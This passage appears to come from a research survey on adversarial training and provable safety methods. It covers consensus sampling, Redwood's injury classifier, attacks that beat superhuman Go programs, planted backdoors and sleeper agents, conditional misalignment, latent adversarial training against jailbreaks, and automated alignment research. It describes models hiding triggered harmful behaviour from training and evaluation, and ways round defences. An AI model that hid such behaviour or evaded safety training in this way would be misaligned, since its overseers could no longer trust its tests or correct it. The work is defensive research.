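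A one-bit message appears in half of all uniformly random strings, so the algorithm had little basis for rejecting strings that contained it. A 16-bit message appears by chance in only one in 65,536 such strings, and the algorithm suppressed longer messages much more strongly. More rounds led to fewer abstentions. This matches the theory, as expected, because the experiment satisfied all of its assumptions.

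The second experiment used Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates images as sequences of tokens. Two of the three sources were ordinary samples from this model. The third hid a fictitious 20-digit credit card number in each image by steganography, and a decoder recovered the number from all 150 test images. For 30 prompts, with s = 2, the algorithm gave the following results.

| Rounds allowed | Abstentions | Images with a hidden number |
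|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0 of 30 |
| 2 | 23% | 0 of 30 |
| 3 | 10% | 0 of 30 |
| 4 | 0% | 0 of 30 |

Picking a source at random would have returned an image with a hidden number a third of the time. With only 30 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the algorithm's failure rate extends to 12%, although the theory gives good reason to think the true rate is far lower.

Kalai and colleagues describe the experiment as a sanity check. It doesn't show that separately built models overlap enough for the method to work, because both ordinary sources were the same model and so overlapped completely. With complete overlap, each round should succeed about half the time, so the abstention rates should be 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%, roughly what the experiment found. The steganographic source was also easy to catch, because it gave its own image a probability of 1 and every other image 0.

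### The earlier copyright algorithm

Consensus sampling extends a method for stopping generative models from reproducing copyrighted works. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, split the training data in two, so that each copyrighted work is in only one half, and train a model on each half. For any copyrighted work, one of the models has never seen it and is very unlikely to reproduce it. The combined model gives each output a probability proportional to the lower of the two models' probabilities.

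Suppose two models have each memorised a different work, which they reproduce half the time, and behave identically otherwise. The lower of the two models' probabilities for each work is then zero, so the combined model never reproduces either. In general, the combined model's probability of copying a work is at most the probability that the model that hasn't seen the work would produce it, divided by the overlap between the two models.

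A variant draws outputs from a model trained on all the data and rejects any output to which that model gives more than 2ᵏ times the probability given by either of two models trained on half of it (k is a threshold here, not the number of models). Vyas and colleagues tested it on a set of small images to which they had added many copies of two extra pictures. With k = 500, the filter rejected 3.5% of outputs, and none of 2,000 samples from the filtered model copied either picture. A threshold as high as 2⁵⁰⁰ can still catch copies because, by their estimate, a model that had never seen a particular picture would reproduce it exactly with a probability of only about 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰.

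The setting is easier than the one Kalai and colleagues consider, because the developers train both models themselves and know that, for each work, one of them is safe. Neither model is designed to block the other's outputs, so taking the lower of the two probabilities, which is equivalent to s = 1, does no harm.

Vyas and colleagues also applied the rule to language models one token at a time, rescaling the lower probabilities at each step to add up to 1. For two models with 350 million parameters each, the rescaling could raise a token's probability above what either model gave it by an average of 0.228 bits, a factor of about 1.17. If that average holds throughout a 500-token text, the total increase is a factor of 2¹¹⁴. This may be tolerable for copyright, because the models' average uncertainty was about 3.2 bits per token, which puts the probability of a typical 500-token text near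 2⁻¹⁶⁰⁰. But for hidden security flaws, a bound of 2¹¹⁴ times the safe models' risk is useful only if that risk is below 2⁻¹¹⁴.

### Later tests and variants

Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, tested consensus sampling on language models that had learned unwanted habits in training. They trained two copies of one model to end every reply with a joke. One copy also learned to begin its replies with "Eagle:" and the other with "Topaz:". Consensus sampling, with up to 64 attempts per request, abstained on all 64 requests. Almost every reply contained a prefix that the other model would almost never write, so the method accepted no replies, even though both models had been trained to end with a joke.

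In another test, some of the models had been trained on harmful medical advice, and the algorithm returned almost no medical answers. In a third test, two models had acquired a preference for pandas or eagles from number sequences with no mention of animals. The algorithm rarely abstained in this test, but its outputs showed more of the preference than those of the best token-by-token rule.

Narang and colleagues prefer token-by-token rules because they can discard a disputed word without discarding the whole reply. One of their rules takes the lowest probability that any model assigns to each possible next token, then rescales, as in the copyright method. In the test with prefixes, it kept the joke in 305 of 320 replies and never produced a prefix. A new model trained on replies generated this way did almost as well, with 301 jokes and no prefixes, and it can be run without the original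 models. However, the effect of rescaling compounds over a long reply, so the guarantee for whole outputs doesn't apply to the token-by-token rule.

Narang and colleagues also tried accepting agreement among three of four models. The share of bad medical answers was then 1 in 80 when one model had been trained on harmful advice, 13 in 80 when two had, and 36 in 80 when three had. They warn that agreement measures support, not correctness, and that one supplier could pose as several.

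*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) removes abstention. If all R rounds fail, its algorithm returns one of the rejected candidates. The risk bound then has an extra term, which is the probability that all R rounds fail multiplied by the probability that the fallback answer is unsafe. The paper treats this term as negligible for large R, but if overlap is very small, nearly every run ends in the fallback and the guarantee has little value.

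The paper reports simulations in which fewer than half of the models were unsafe. Ordinary consensus sampling abstained in 72% of runs, returned an answer from a safe model in 20%, and returned one from an unsafe model in the remaining 8% or so. The new algorithm, which does not abstain, returned an answer from a safe model in 83% of runs and from an unsafe model in about 17%. Ordinary consensus sampling therefore looks better for preventing catastrophes, although the new algorithm does better when abstentions count as failures.

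### Repeated use

Kalai and colleagues show that a single response can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits of a secret held by the unsafe models. The algorithm behaves as if it drew R candidates from the safe models and let the unsafe ones influence only which candidate it returns or whether it abstains, which gives them R + 1 options. With R = 5, the limit is about 2.6 bits, far too little to reveal the 67-bit card number in the image experiment. The limit applies to each response separately, however, so 26 responses could in the worst case leak the whole number.

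A user who resubmits a prompt after each abstention effectively raises R, and with it the risk bound. The copyright method has a similar weakness. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) notes that the definition used by Vyas and colleagues guarantees nothing against a user who sends many prompts, and proves that a model can meet this definition and still enable verbatim copying.

Kosoy's concern that harmless-looking actions can be dangerous in sequence also applies to consensus sampling, because no set of unsafe outputs would include any of the individual steps. Kalai and colleagues leave extending the method to several interactions, including those of agents, as an open problem.

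## Experiments with adversarial training on classifiers and game-playing systems

Consensus sampling has a proof about its outputs, but the evidence for adversarial training of deep networks is mostly experimental. Researchers train a model against some attacks, then attack it again and record how often it fails, or how much work it takes to find the next failure.

### Image classifiers

Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and lorries. In the usual test, the attacker may change every colour value in an image by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, a change people hardly notice. *Auto-ART* (2026), which reviews the literature, traces this standard to the min-max method that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017.

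Stronger attacks showed that many later defences were weaker than they had first appeared. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. According to *Auto-ART*, its creators retested more than 50 defended models with it and found that most of the reported accuracies were over 10 percentage points too high. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, now uses AutoAttack to score models. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust models published between 2018 and 2024 on its CIFAR-10 leaderboard.

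Accuracy under attack is still far below accuracy on unaltered images. One adversarially trained network compared in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) labels 86% of unaltered images correctly, but only 48% to 60% under attack, depending on the attack. This is one research network and not the record holder, but even a record holder's failure rate would have to be several orders of magnitude lower than this network's to be tolerable where one failure is a catastrophe.

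Accuracy drops further if the attacker is allowed to make larger changes. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports AutoAttack results for a small network at four sizes of change. As the changes get larger, the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 47% to 33%, then 22%, and finally 11%, which is close to the 10% a program would score by giving every image the same label.

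The attack used in training matters too, because training against a weak attack can leave a model with no protection against a stronger one. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, a network trained against a quick one-step attack had zero accuracy under AutoAttack at the largest size of change, while one trained against a slower ten-step attack kept about 4%.

### Redwood's injury classifier

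Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, took up a project Christiano had proposed and designed an experiment as a small-scale model of avoiding catastrophes. Ziegler and colleagues built a system that reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth, in which nobody may be injured. The attackers could write any text, whereas attackers of image classifiers can usually make only small changes to an image.

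The system's generator, a language model trained on fan fiction, proposes a sentence, and a much smaller classifier estimates the probability that the sentence introduces an injury. If the estimate is above a threshold, the system discards the sentence and the generator proposes another. After 100 rejections, the system outputs nothing. An injury is any harm to a person or animal at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, including illness and death. A catastrophe is an injurious sentence that the classifier lets through.

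The team chose injuries because ordinary people can recognise them in a story but no simple program can. They assumed that people could check tens of thousands of sentences during training but not hundreds of millions once the model was in use. The detector in the Alignment Research Center's example is similarly practical to run only during training.

The team trained the first classifier, the baseline, on 166,210 passages that contractors had labelled. Injuries are rare in the stories, so the team searched for passages likely to describe them, such as those containing "sliced" and the name of a weapon but no words for food. About 10% of the resulting passages were injurious. The team trained the classifier to treat a passage as injurious if a contractor was unsure about it.

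Three rounds of adversarial training followed:

1. Contractors wrote injurious passages by hand on a web page that showed the classifier's score, and could submit a passage once the score fell below 5%. This produced 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased the handwritten passages, and the team kept the paraphrases that the classifier still accepted. This added 12,514 examples.
3. Contractors rewrote passages with a software tool. It highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and offered plausible replacements for any word, ranked by how far each would lower the score. This added 4,904 examples.

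After each round, the team trained a new classifier on all the data collected so far. They removed an ordinary passage for every adversarial one they added, so that every classifier learned from the same number of examples.

The team also tried to automate the attack by training a language model to write passages on which two classifiers disagreed. In many cases, one classifier had merely rejected a harmless passage. The model's passages also became repetitive, and the team abandoned the approach.

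### The threshold and the failure rate

A lower threshold lets fewer injuries through but discards more harmless sentences. The team asked people to compare filtered sentences with unfiltered ones, then chose the lowest threshold at which the filtered sentences were still almost as good. This threshold was about 0.2%, so the system discards a sentence if the classifier's estimated chance of an injury is above about 1 in 500. At this setting, the classifiers reject about a quarter of harmless passages and more than half of the generator's proposals.

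To measure the failure rate on ordinary stories, the team collected 100,033 new passages, of which 2,447 were injurious. They also estimated how often the whole system would output an injurious sentence, given that it keeps drawing sentences until the classifier accepts one.

| Training data | Injuries missed, of 2,447 | Injuries per 100,000 outputs (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 3.0 (0–7.0) |
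| With handwritten attacks | 3 | 4.9 (0–10.0) |
| With paraphrases as well | 2 | 3.4 (0–8.0) |
| With tool-assisted rewrites as well | 2 | 2.2 (0–5.6) |

The four classifiers are indistinguishable on this test. Without a filter, about 2.4% of the generator's sentences introduce an injury, so even the baseline classifier reduces the rate by a factor of about 800. Nearly all of the system's reliability on ordinary stories therefore comes from the strict threshold rather than adversarial training. The threshold has little downside here because the generator can always propose another sentence.

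The intervals are probably too narrow. Ziegler and colleagues warn that they may have missed a few failures on prompts where the classifier rejects almost everything, and that these would raise the estimate substantially. Even if the final figure is right, a service that wrote 100 million sentences would output about 2,200 sentences describing injuries.

### How long the next failure took to find

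Adversarial training made the classifier harder to attack. Without the tool, contractors needed an average of 20 minutes to find a failure in the baseline (95% interval 16 to 24) and 44 minutes in the final classifier (31 to 67). With the tool, the average rose from 13 minutes (12 to 14) to 26 (24 to 29). One version of the paper's abstract describes the increase without the tool as a tripling, but these averages give a factor of 2.2, with an interval from 1.5 to 3.5.

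The final classifier also caught most of the passages that contractors had written to fool earlier classifiers. Passages written to fool the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, which suggests that training had introduced few of its remaining failures.

The failures also seemed to become milder. One researcher rated ten successful attacks on each classifier without knowing which classifier they had fooled. The worst attack on the baseline revealed that a character had lost a hand, while the worst on the final classifier only implied that somebody's father had died. But forty passages rated by one person are weak evidence, and the team could write more serious failures than the contractors did.

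The team estimated that finding one failure of the baseline by random sampling would require labelling about 30,000 sentences, at a cost of around $10,000, while a contractor with the tool could find one for about $8. This difference does not amount to the thousandfold oversampling that would restore a statistical guarantee, because the contractors could write sentences that the generator would almost never produce, and nobody knows how well their attacks covered the sentences it would produce.

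### The later reassessment

Redwood's team later concluded that their first announcement had been too positive. They had aimed to build a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injury, and they fell well short. Random sampling still found failures, at a rate that adversarial training had not measurably reduced. Some of the remaining failures were serious. Using the tool, a team member took about 40 minutes to write a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the classifier gave it a 0.1% chance of containing an injury.

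A further check showed that the classifier had barely learned from the attacks. It rated over 99% of the rewritten passages held back from training as more likely harmless than injurious, although most of them were injurious. The strict threshold had hidden this, since an injury score of 1% is enough for rejection. The team suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier recognising the style of the contractors' passages. It may have learned to give that style slightly higher injury scores without getting any better at recognising injuries.

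The team's method of collecting attacks probably contributed. Contractors were told to push the score as low as possible while keeping the passage injurious, which encouraged borderline cases. Labellers disagreed on 10% of the adversarial test passages but only 0.4% of the ordinary ones, which suggests that the adversarial passages were more often borderline. The team also updated the classifier only once during the third round, so contractors could reuse a trick many times. The team thought that paying for the most serious failures and retraining after every small batch would have worked better.

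One reader objected that a doubling falls far short of a safety guarantee. He had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude, enough that an unaided person couldn't find a failure. Several doublings might achieve that, but he expected the first to be the easiest, and it took nearly 19,000 adversarial examples, most of them paraphrases. Raising the time needed to find a failure from 26 minutes to a full working year would take about twelve more doublings.

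A member of the team replied that 4,900 rewritten passages are very few for a model of that size and that a larger model should learn more from each. That is plausible, and the team were probably right that they had not demonstrated a negative result either, because mistakes in training could explain the outcome. But the objection still accurately describes what they achieved.

In nearly all the failures, the classifier let an injury through because it hadn't understood the scene, so they were benign in the sense defined earlier. A larger model would make fewer such mistakes, even without any progress on preventing models from competently causing harm. The team therefore wanted future experiments to use tasks in which only a capable model can cause a catastrophe, so that a model could avoid one by not taking the actions that cause it.

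### Superhuman programs that lose to weak opponents

Robustness should be much easier to achieve in the board game Go. The best programs play far better than any human, the rules determine who has won, and an attacker can only place stones or pass. Go programs also learn by playing against themselves, so they face an opponent throughout training.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search through possible continuations. More search, measured in visits per move, makes it stronger.

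The attackers trained an adversary program on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network during training but couldn't see its weights. It first learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The trick won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. A hand-written rule against early passing stopped the trick, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games.

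Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it exploited a different weakness. The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning often stays above 99% until one move before the capture. This cyclic attack won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a level well beyond the best human players. At 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, it still won 72% of 50 games.

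The adversary loses to amateur Go players. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the attack from its game records and used it to win over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. KataGo had been popular with professionals and enthusiasts since 2019. As far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the weakness before, although an opponent who looks for it can trigger the failure in nearly every game.

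### Retraining KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began a mild form of adversarial training, in which 0.08% of KataGo's practice games started from positions where a cyclic attack was already under way. By May 2023, this training had enabled KataGo to win 94% of 2,000 games against the original adversary even without search, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. In a test with some search, the adversary won none of 50 games.

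Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the retrained KataGo. Its win rate at 4,096 visits recovered to 47%, using a slightly different version of the same attack. The earlier result, in which the adversary won none of 50 games, had therefore shown only that the retrained KataGo could beat that version of the adversary.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences by training new adversaries against each defended program. The table shows how often each adversary won and how much computing power was used to train it, as a share of that used to train the defended program.

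| Program under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023, retrained | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023, retrained further | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024, retrained further | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024, retrained further | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
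| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The first defence was KataGo's own retraining, which had continued for longer and covered more positions. A new cyclic adversary beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games. Another adversary exploited a different kind of weakness, getting KataGo to give away two stones needlessly in a position where the rule against repetition prevents it from recapturing. This adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits, though it did less well against deeper search. The developer added positions from both attacks to the training data, and Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic adversary that beat the updated version.

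The second defence consisted of nine rounds of training. In each round, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary until it stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the new KataGo. Given enough search, each version of KataGo beat the adversary it had trained against in more than 95% of games. But the last adversary beat the last version of KataGo in 59% of games at 4,096 visits.

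The researchers also trained a separate adversary without access to the intermediate versions, which a real attacker would also lack. With 5% of the defended program's compute, it won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the nine rounds had given some protection. The rounds also seem to have weakened the program's play, since the final version lost 66% of its games against the original at 4,096 visits.

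For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues used a transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might be why the program misjudged large rings. A transformer can relate distant points directly. The team's transformer program reached roughly the level of top professionals, but a cyclic adversary beat it in 78% of games.

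This adversary used more total compute than the transformer program, which was trained only briefly. The result therefore shows that the weakness existed, but not that it could be found with little compute. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a network that combines the transformer and convolutional designs. Tseng and colleagues describe it as more robust than a convolutional network but still vulnerable.

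They suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program whose only opponent chooses moves exactly as it does may never explore such positions. Their results apply to programs up to May 2024. The KataGo project released a stronger network in March 2026, and the earlier win rates may not apply to it.

### Unseen versions of the same attack

Most of the attacks that beat the defended programs were variations on the ring, with changes to its size, its position or the stones inside it. People find these differences trivial, and an amateur can defend against any of the variations by capturing the group inside the ring before the attacker captures the ring. KataGo learned to handle the many examples it had trained on, but it never learned the general idea, which a beginner learns in one lesson.

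Tseng and colleagues propose a standard called human robustness. A program meets it if there is no point in a game where an ordinarily skilled person, taking over for a few moves, would reliably do much better. None of the defended programs met it. The standard seems useful beyond Go because it counts only failures that a person could easily have prevented. Redwood's classifier would also fail it, since it missed an injury that anyone would recognise, in which a man's eyes explode.

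Both groups of experiments also measure robustness by how much contractor time or computing power it takes to find the next failure. For Go, Tseng and colleagues define it as the least compute that any training method needs to produce an adversary with a given win rate. Nobody can try every method, so an experiment gives only an upper limit on that amount, which a better attack can lower. With Redwood's tool, for example, contractors needed 13 minutes instead of 20 to break the baseline classifier, even though the classifier hadn't changed.

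A failed search for attacks can therefore be misleading. In the nine-round experiment, the adversaries in rounds five, six and eight did poorly against their target programs, and a developer who stopped there might have thought the defence had succeeded. But the final adversary, which was trained for longer, beat all of those programs even when they searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck in training.

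Defending against any fixed attack took little compute, which gives some reason for optimism. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as training against them, so a faster way to generate varied attacks would allow many more rounds, and a program trained on a large enough collection might eventually learn the general idea. Tseng and colleagues suggest relaxed adversarial training to speed up the search. They also suggest defences that keep learning during an attack, which would suit a Go program that can lose a few games first without serious harm.

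## Experiments with adversarial training against hidden conditional behaviour

When an attack on a Go program stopped working, nobody could tell how many other attacks would still work. Researchers can avoid this problem by creating a failure themselves. They train a model to misbehave whenever its input contains a chosen trigger, apply a defence that does not use the trigger, and then test whether the trigger still causes the misbehaviour.

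A model organism is a model in which researchers have deliberately planted a behaviour. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, recommend measuring how often the behaviour appears on inputs that contain the trigger and on matching inputs with the trigger removed. The planting has worked if the behaviour is common with the trigger and rare without it. If it is common in both cases, the model has learned to misbehave whether or not the trigger is present.

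Suppose a model shows the hidden behaviour in 95% of tests with the trigger and 2% of tests without it. A defence then lowers the second rate to 0% but leaves the first at 95%. A developer who doesn't know the trigger sees only the improvement in the second rate.

### "Sleeper Agents"

In 2019 Hubinger suggested that a model might use the date to tell whether it was still in training. In January 2024 he and his colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, an experiment with a planted date-based trigger. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes the sleeper agent from that experiment as a model designed to behave harmfully when a prompt indicated that the year was 2024.

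The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that hidden conditional behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of good answers), reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they hid the behaviour more effectively and gave a false impression of safety.

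A red team may find prompts that set off the behaviour by accident because they resemble the trigger. Training then penalises the model for misbehaving on those prompts. The model can avoid the penalty by dropping the behaviour altogether, or by responding only to a more exact version of the trigger. Because the real trigger never appears in the training data, nothing there favours the first solution over the second, and the model stops misbehaving on the red team's prompts in either case.

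### Planted and unplanned triggers

One objection is that a planted behaviour may be embedded differently from one that arises as a by-product of ordinary training. It might be easier to remove, or it might be harder because someone trained the model specifically to have it.

Wang, Bau and Wallace found that planting a hidden behaviour in a model can damage it in other ways. They examined 80 published organisms, each a small language model trained to follow a hidden rule in yes-or-no decisions such as whether to buy a car. On a scale where the original model scores 100%, the organisms averaged 85.7% for the quality of their conversation and 46.7% for how natural their written reasoning looked. Planting the same rules by a different training method avoided much of this loss. In another comparison, two organisms both showed the planted behaviour about 71% of the time, but one conversed normally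 and the other kept repeating itself. The study concerned tools for inspecting models rather than adversarial training, but a defence tested on a damaged model could also succeed or fail because of the damage.

There is better evidence that conditional misbehaviour can arise without anybody designing a trigger. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on a mixture of code with security flaws and ordinary helpful conversations. Earlier work had shown that training on flawed code makes models misbehave much more widely, for example by lying or giving dangerous advice. When flawed code made up 20% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard test questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 22.3% when it was instructed to format its answer as Python code.

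Dubiński and colleagues also tried training on the flawed code first and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, as a developer might do to repair a model. Misaligned answers to the standard questions almost disappeared. Adding the Python instruction raised the rate about tenfold, to 0.41%. That is only about ten answers out of 2,400, but the original GPT-4o gave none. The result was the kind that worried readers of *Sleeper Agents*, a model that passes the standard tests but misbehaves when a prompt resembles its earlier training data. The repair wasn't adversarial training, however, since nobody searched for inputs on which the model failed. They also cite a 2025 case in which MacDiarmid and colleagues found misalignment limited to certain contexts after RLHF.

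Some fixes create a new trigger. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable, hoping the model won't show it elsewhere. In one test, training on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography led GPT-4.1 to identify itself as Hitler 31% of the time when a question had the same format as those examples. Inoculation reduced the rate to 1% or less in seven of ten models. Restoring the instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%, and even instructions with the opposite meaning triggered the behaviour at substantial rates.

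*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) treats the leftover instruction as a learned trigger. Its method restores the instruction during training and teaches the model to answer as if the instruction were absent. Developers can do this only for triggers they know, so the tests also include paraphrases and other prompts that might reactivate the behaviour. The tests use eight questions, with five answers to each. Even if all 40 answers were good, a misalignment rate of about 7% would still be possible by the rule of three.

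### How latent adversarial training works

Developers who don't know the trigger need a way to train against it without writing it down. Relaxed adversarial training would have an overseer reason about inputs that nobody can construct. In latent adversarial training, the adversary alters the model's activations (the numbers each layer of the network passes to the next) rather than its inputs.

Let f be the part of the model up to some chosen layer and g the rest, so that the output for an input x is g(f(x)). Training repeats these steps:

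1. Run f on a training input x to get the activations f(x).
2. Hold the model fixed and search for a change δ to the activations, no larger than a limit ε, that makes the final output as wrong as possible.
3. Run g on the altered activations f(x) + δ.
4. Adjust the parameters of f and g so that the output is closer to the correct answer y, in spite of the change.

The objective is

min over θ of the sum over examples of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

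This is the min-max objective for image classifiers, except that δ is added after f instead of to x.

The method might work because a trigger can affect the output only by changing the activations. An adversary can't supply the factors of RSA-2048, but it may be able to push the activations into the state they would be in if the model had recognised those factors. However, many patterns of activation correspond to no possible input, so training may guard against failures that can't happen. The limit on δ may also keep the adversary from reaching the pattern that the real trigger produces.

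### Tests on planted backdoors

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) planted eight backdoors in each of several models. They then trained the models further on clean data, using latent adversarial training, ordinary adversarial training, or random changes to the activations. None of the further training used the triggers.

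The clearest gains were in image classification. Casper and colleagues plotted each method's best trade-offs between accuracy on ordinary images and robustness, then compared the areas under the curves. The latent method improved this area by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did, both for kinds of attack not used in training and for backdoors triggered by a patch pasted onto the image. But for triggers that occur naturally in photographs, the advantage was only 1.5%, and a deployed model seems much more likely to encounter this last kind of trigger by chance. Ordinary adversarial training also made the classifier more vulnerable to some attacks it hadn't trained on.

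The next test used Redwood's data on injuries in stories, including the attacks its contractors had written. The latent method's advantage was 1.1% against those attacks and 1.0% against planted backdoors. The "ordinary" method in the language experiments altered the numerical codes that represent words, because a gradient search can't change text smoothly. It therefore differed from Redwood's procedure, which trained on actual sentences.

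In text generation, the latent method removed eight backdoors better than ordinary adversarial training did with one set of training data, but worse with another. In some settings, all three methods, including the random changes, made a backdoor more entrenched.

Casper and colleagues also tried attacking several layers and kept one that gave good accuracy and robustness. A developer who didn't know the trigger could compare layers on ordinary accuracy but couldn't check whether training against attacks on a given layer had removed the backdoor. Casper and colleagues acknowledged that the method was less predictable than ordinary adversarial training and took more effort to configure.

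### Aiming at a known kind of harm

Sheshadri and colleagues used an adversary that looks for a change δ that makes the model produce a particular harmful answer, rather than just any wrong output. They then trained the model to give the harmless answer despite the change. They attacked four layers spread evenly through the network, and altered only the activations for the prompt.

They tested this on five models that other researchers had trained to give harmful help when a prompt contained a secret keyword. The baseline defence was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers. The defenders didn't use the keywords, but they had a separate collection of harmful text, so they knew roughly what the hidden behaviour was. The table shows the average safety score of answers from four of the models, where a higher score means safer answers.

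| Keyword | With keyword, before defence | With keyword, after DPO | With keyword, after DPO and latent training | Without keyword, after DPO and latent training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

DPO alone left every score below zero, and in the fifth model it made the backdoor slightly stronger. Adding latent training greatly improved the results for all five models. Compared with DPO alone, it lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by less than one percentage point.

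After latent training, however, the keywords still lowered the safety score by 1.1 to 3.9 points, compared with 8 to 15 points before it. We also can't tell from an average score whether the remaining harm came from many slightly worse answers or a few disastrous ones.

In another condition, the defenders trained on a red team's attempts to reconstruct the keywords, which is closer to ordinary adversarial training with an imperfect adversary. DPO alone brought the score of one of the four models in the table slightly above zero and left the other three at about −4. With latent training added, the scores ranged from 0.7 to 3.8. Approximate guesses at the trigger were therefore much less useful on their own than attacks on the activations.

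Latent adversarial training also helped against jailbreaks. One attack that writes the opening of the model's reply for it succeeded against Llama 3 in 49% of attempts. Ordinary training to refuse harmful requests reduced this to 14%, and a version with latent adversarial training reduced it to 7%. The model's score on general knowledge fell by about 2.5 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues could still get past the defence with attacks written by hand.

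Sheshadri and colleagues suggested that latent adversarial training solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*. That seems too strong, because they tested keyword backdoors rather than the models from *Sleeper Agents*, and all their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters. Another of their experiments suggests that the method may suppress a capability without removing it. After training models to forget hazardous knowledge, they retrained them repeatedly on just two examples of it. The models that had received latent adversarial training recovered about 60% of the lost performance on average, compared with 75% for the others. The researchers also wrote that they had not yet confirmed that the method removes the circuitry behind harmful behaviour.

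Newer work has tried to make the method apply more broadly and need less data. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) applies it to 66 statements about personality traits, where earlier versions used between 500 and 4,500 harmful examples. The training mentions no harms, so every harmful request in the test is of a kind the model hasn't trained on, which makes the test more demanding. The training also doesn't require knowing what the hidden behaviour is. But if a model's bad behaviour depends on a narrow trigger, training it to have a generally good character could still leave that behaviour intact.

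*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces the computation adversarial training requires by updating fewer parameters and finding attacks on a smaller stand-in for the model. Its experiments cover language models used as classifiers, and it leaves open-ended text generation for later work.

### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

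Another approach is to search over training methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents do this for ten problems, including deception, flattery of users, jailbreaks and reward hacking. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each problem. Each agent proposed a method, trained a small open model with it for about 30 minutes, and received scores on three to five benchmarks. It repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours.

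Few of the 1,601 proposed methods look like adversarial training in the strict sense, which involves searching for inputs that defeat the current model. The closest technique, used by 41% of them, adds injected instructions, jailbreak text or false premises to the training inputs. This exposes the model to attacks but need not involve such a search. More than half of the methods used pairs of nearly identical examples, such as the same question with and without pressure from the user, to teach the model what should and shouldn't change its answer. The main training method was usually supervised fine-tuning (56%) or preference optimisation (28%).

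Chen and colleagues tested generalisation with a benchmark hidden from the agents, models up to 4.7 times larger, and Petri, a tool that conducts adversarial conversations over several turns. The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten problems, and the gains carried over to the larger models. The trained models also had safer Petri scores in almost every case, but the size of the improvement varied widely. At three turns, the score for prompt injection fell from 8.7 to 2.1, where lower is safer, while the score for deception fell only from 7.5 to 5.7.

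Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on the deception benchmarks, while human researchers' ideas closed 20%. The comparison is unfair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

More important for adversarial training, the agents' methods barely generalised when they had only one benchmark to improve. On prompt injection, their best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on one they hadn't seen, and it made another worse. Three similar experiments on jailbreaks also found almost no average transfer. As with KataGo, success against one set of attacks did not reliably predict success against the next. Training on several different sets seems to have made the main results generalise.

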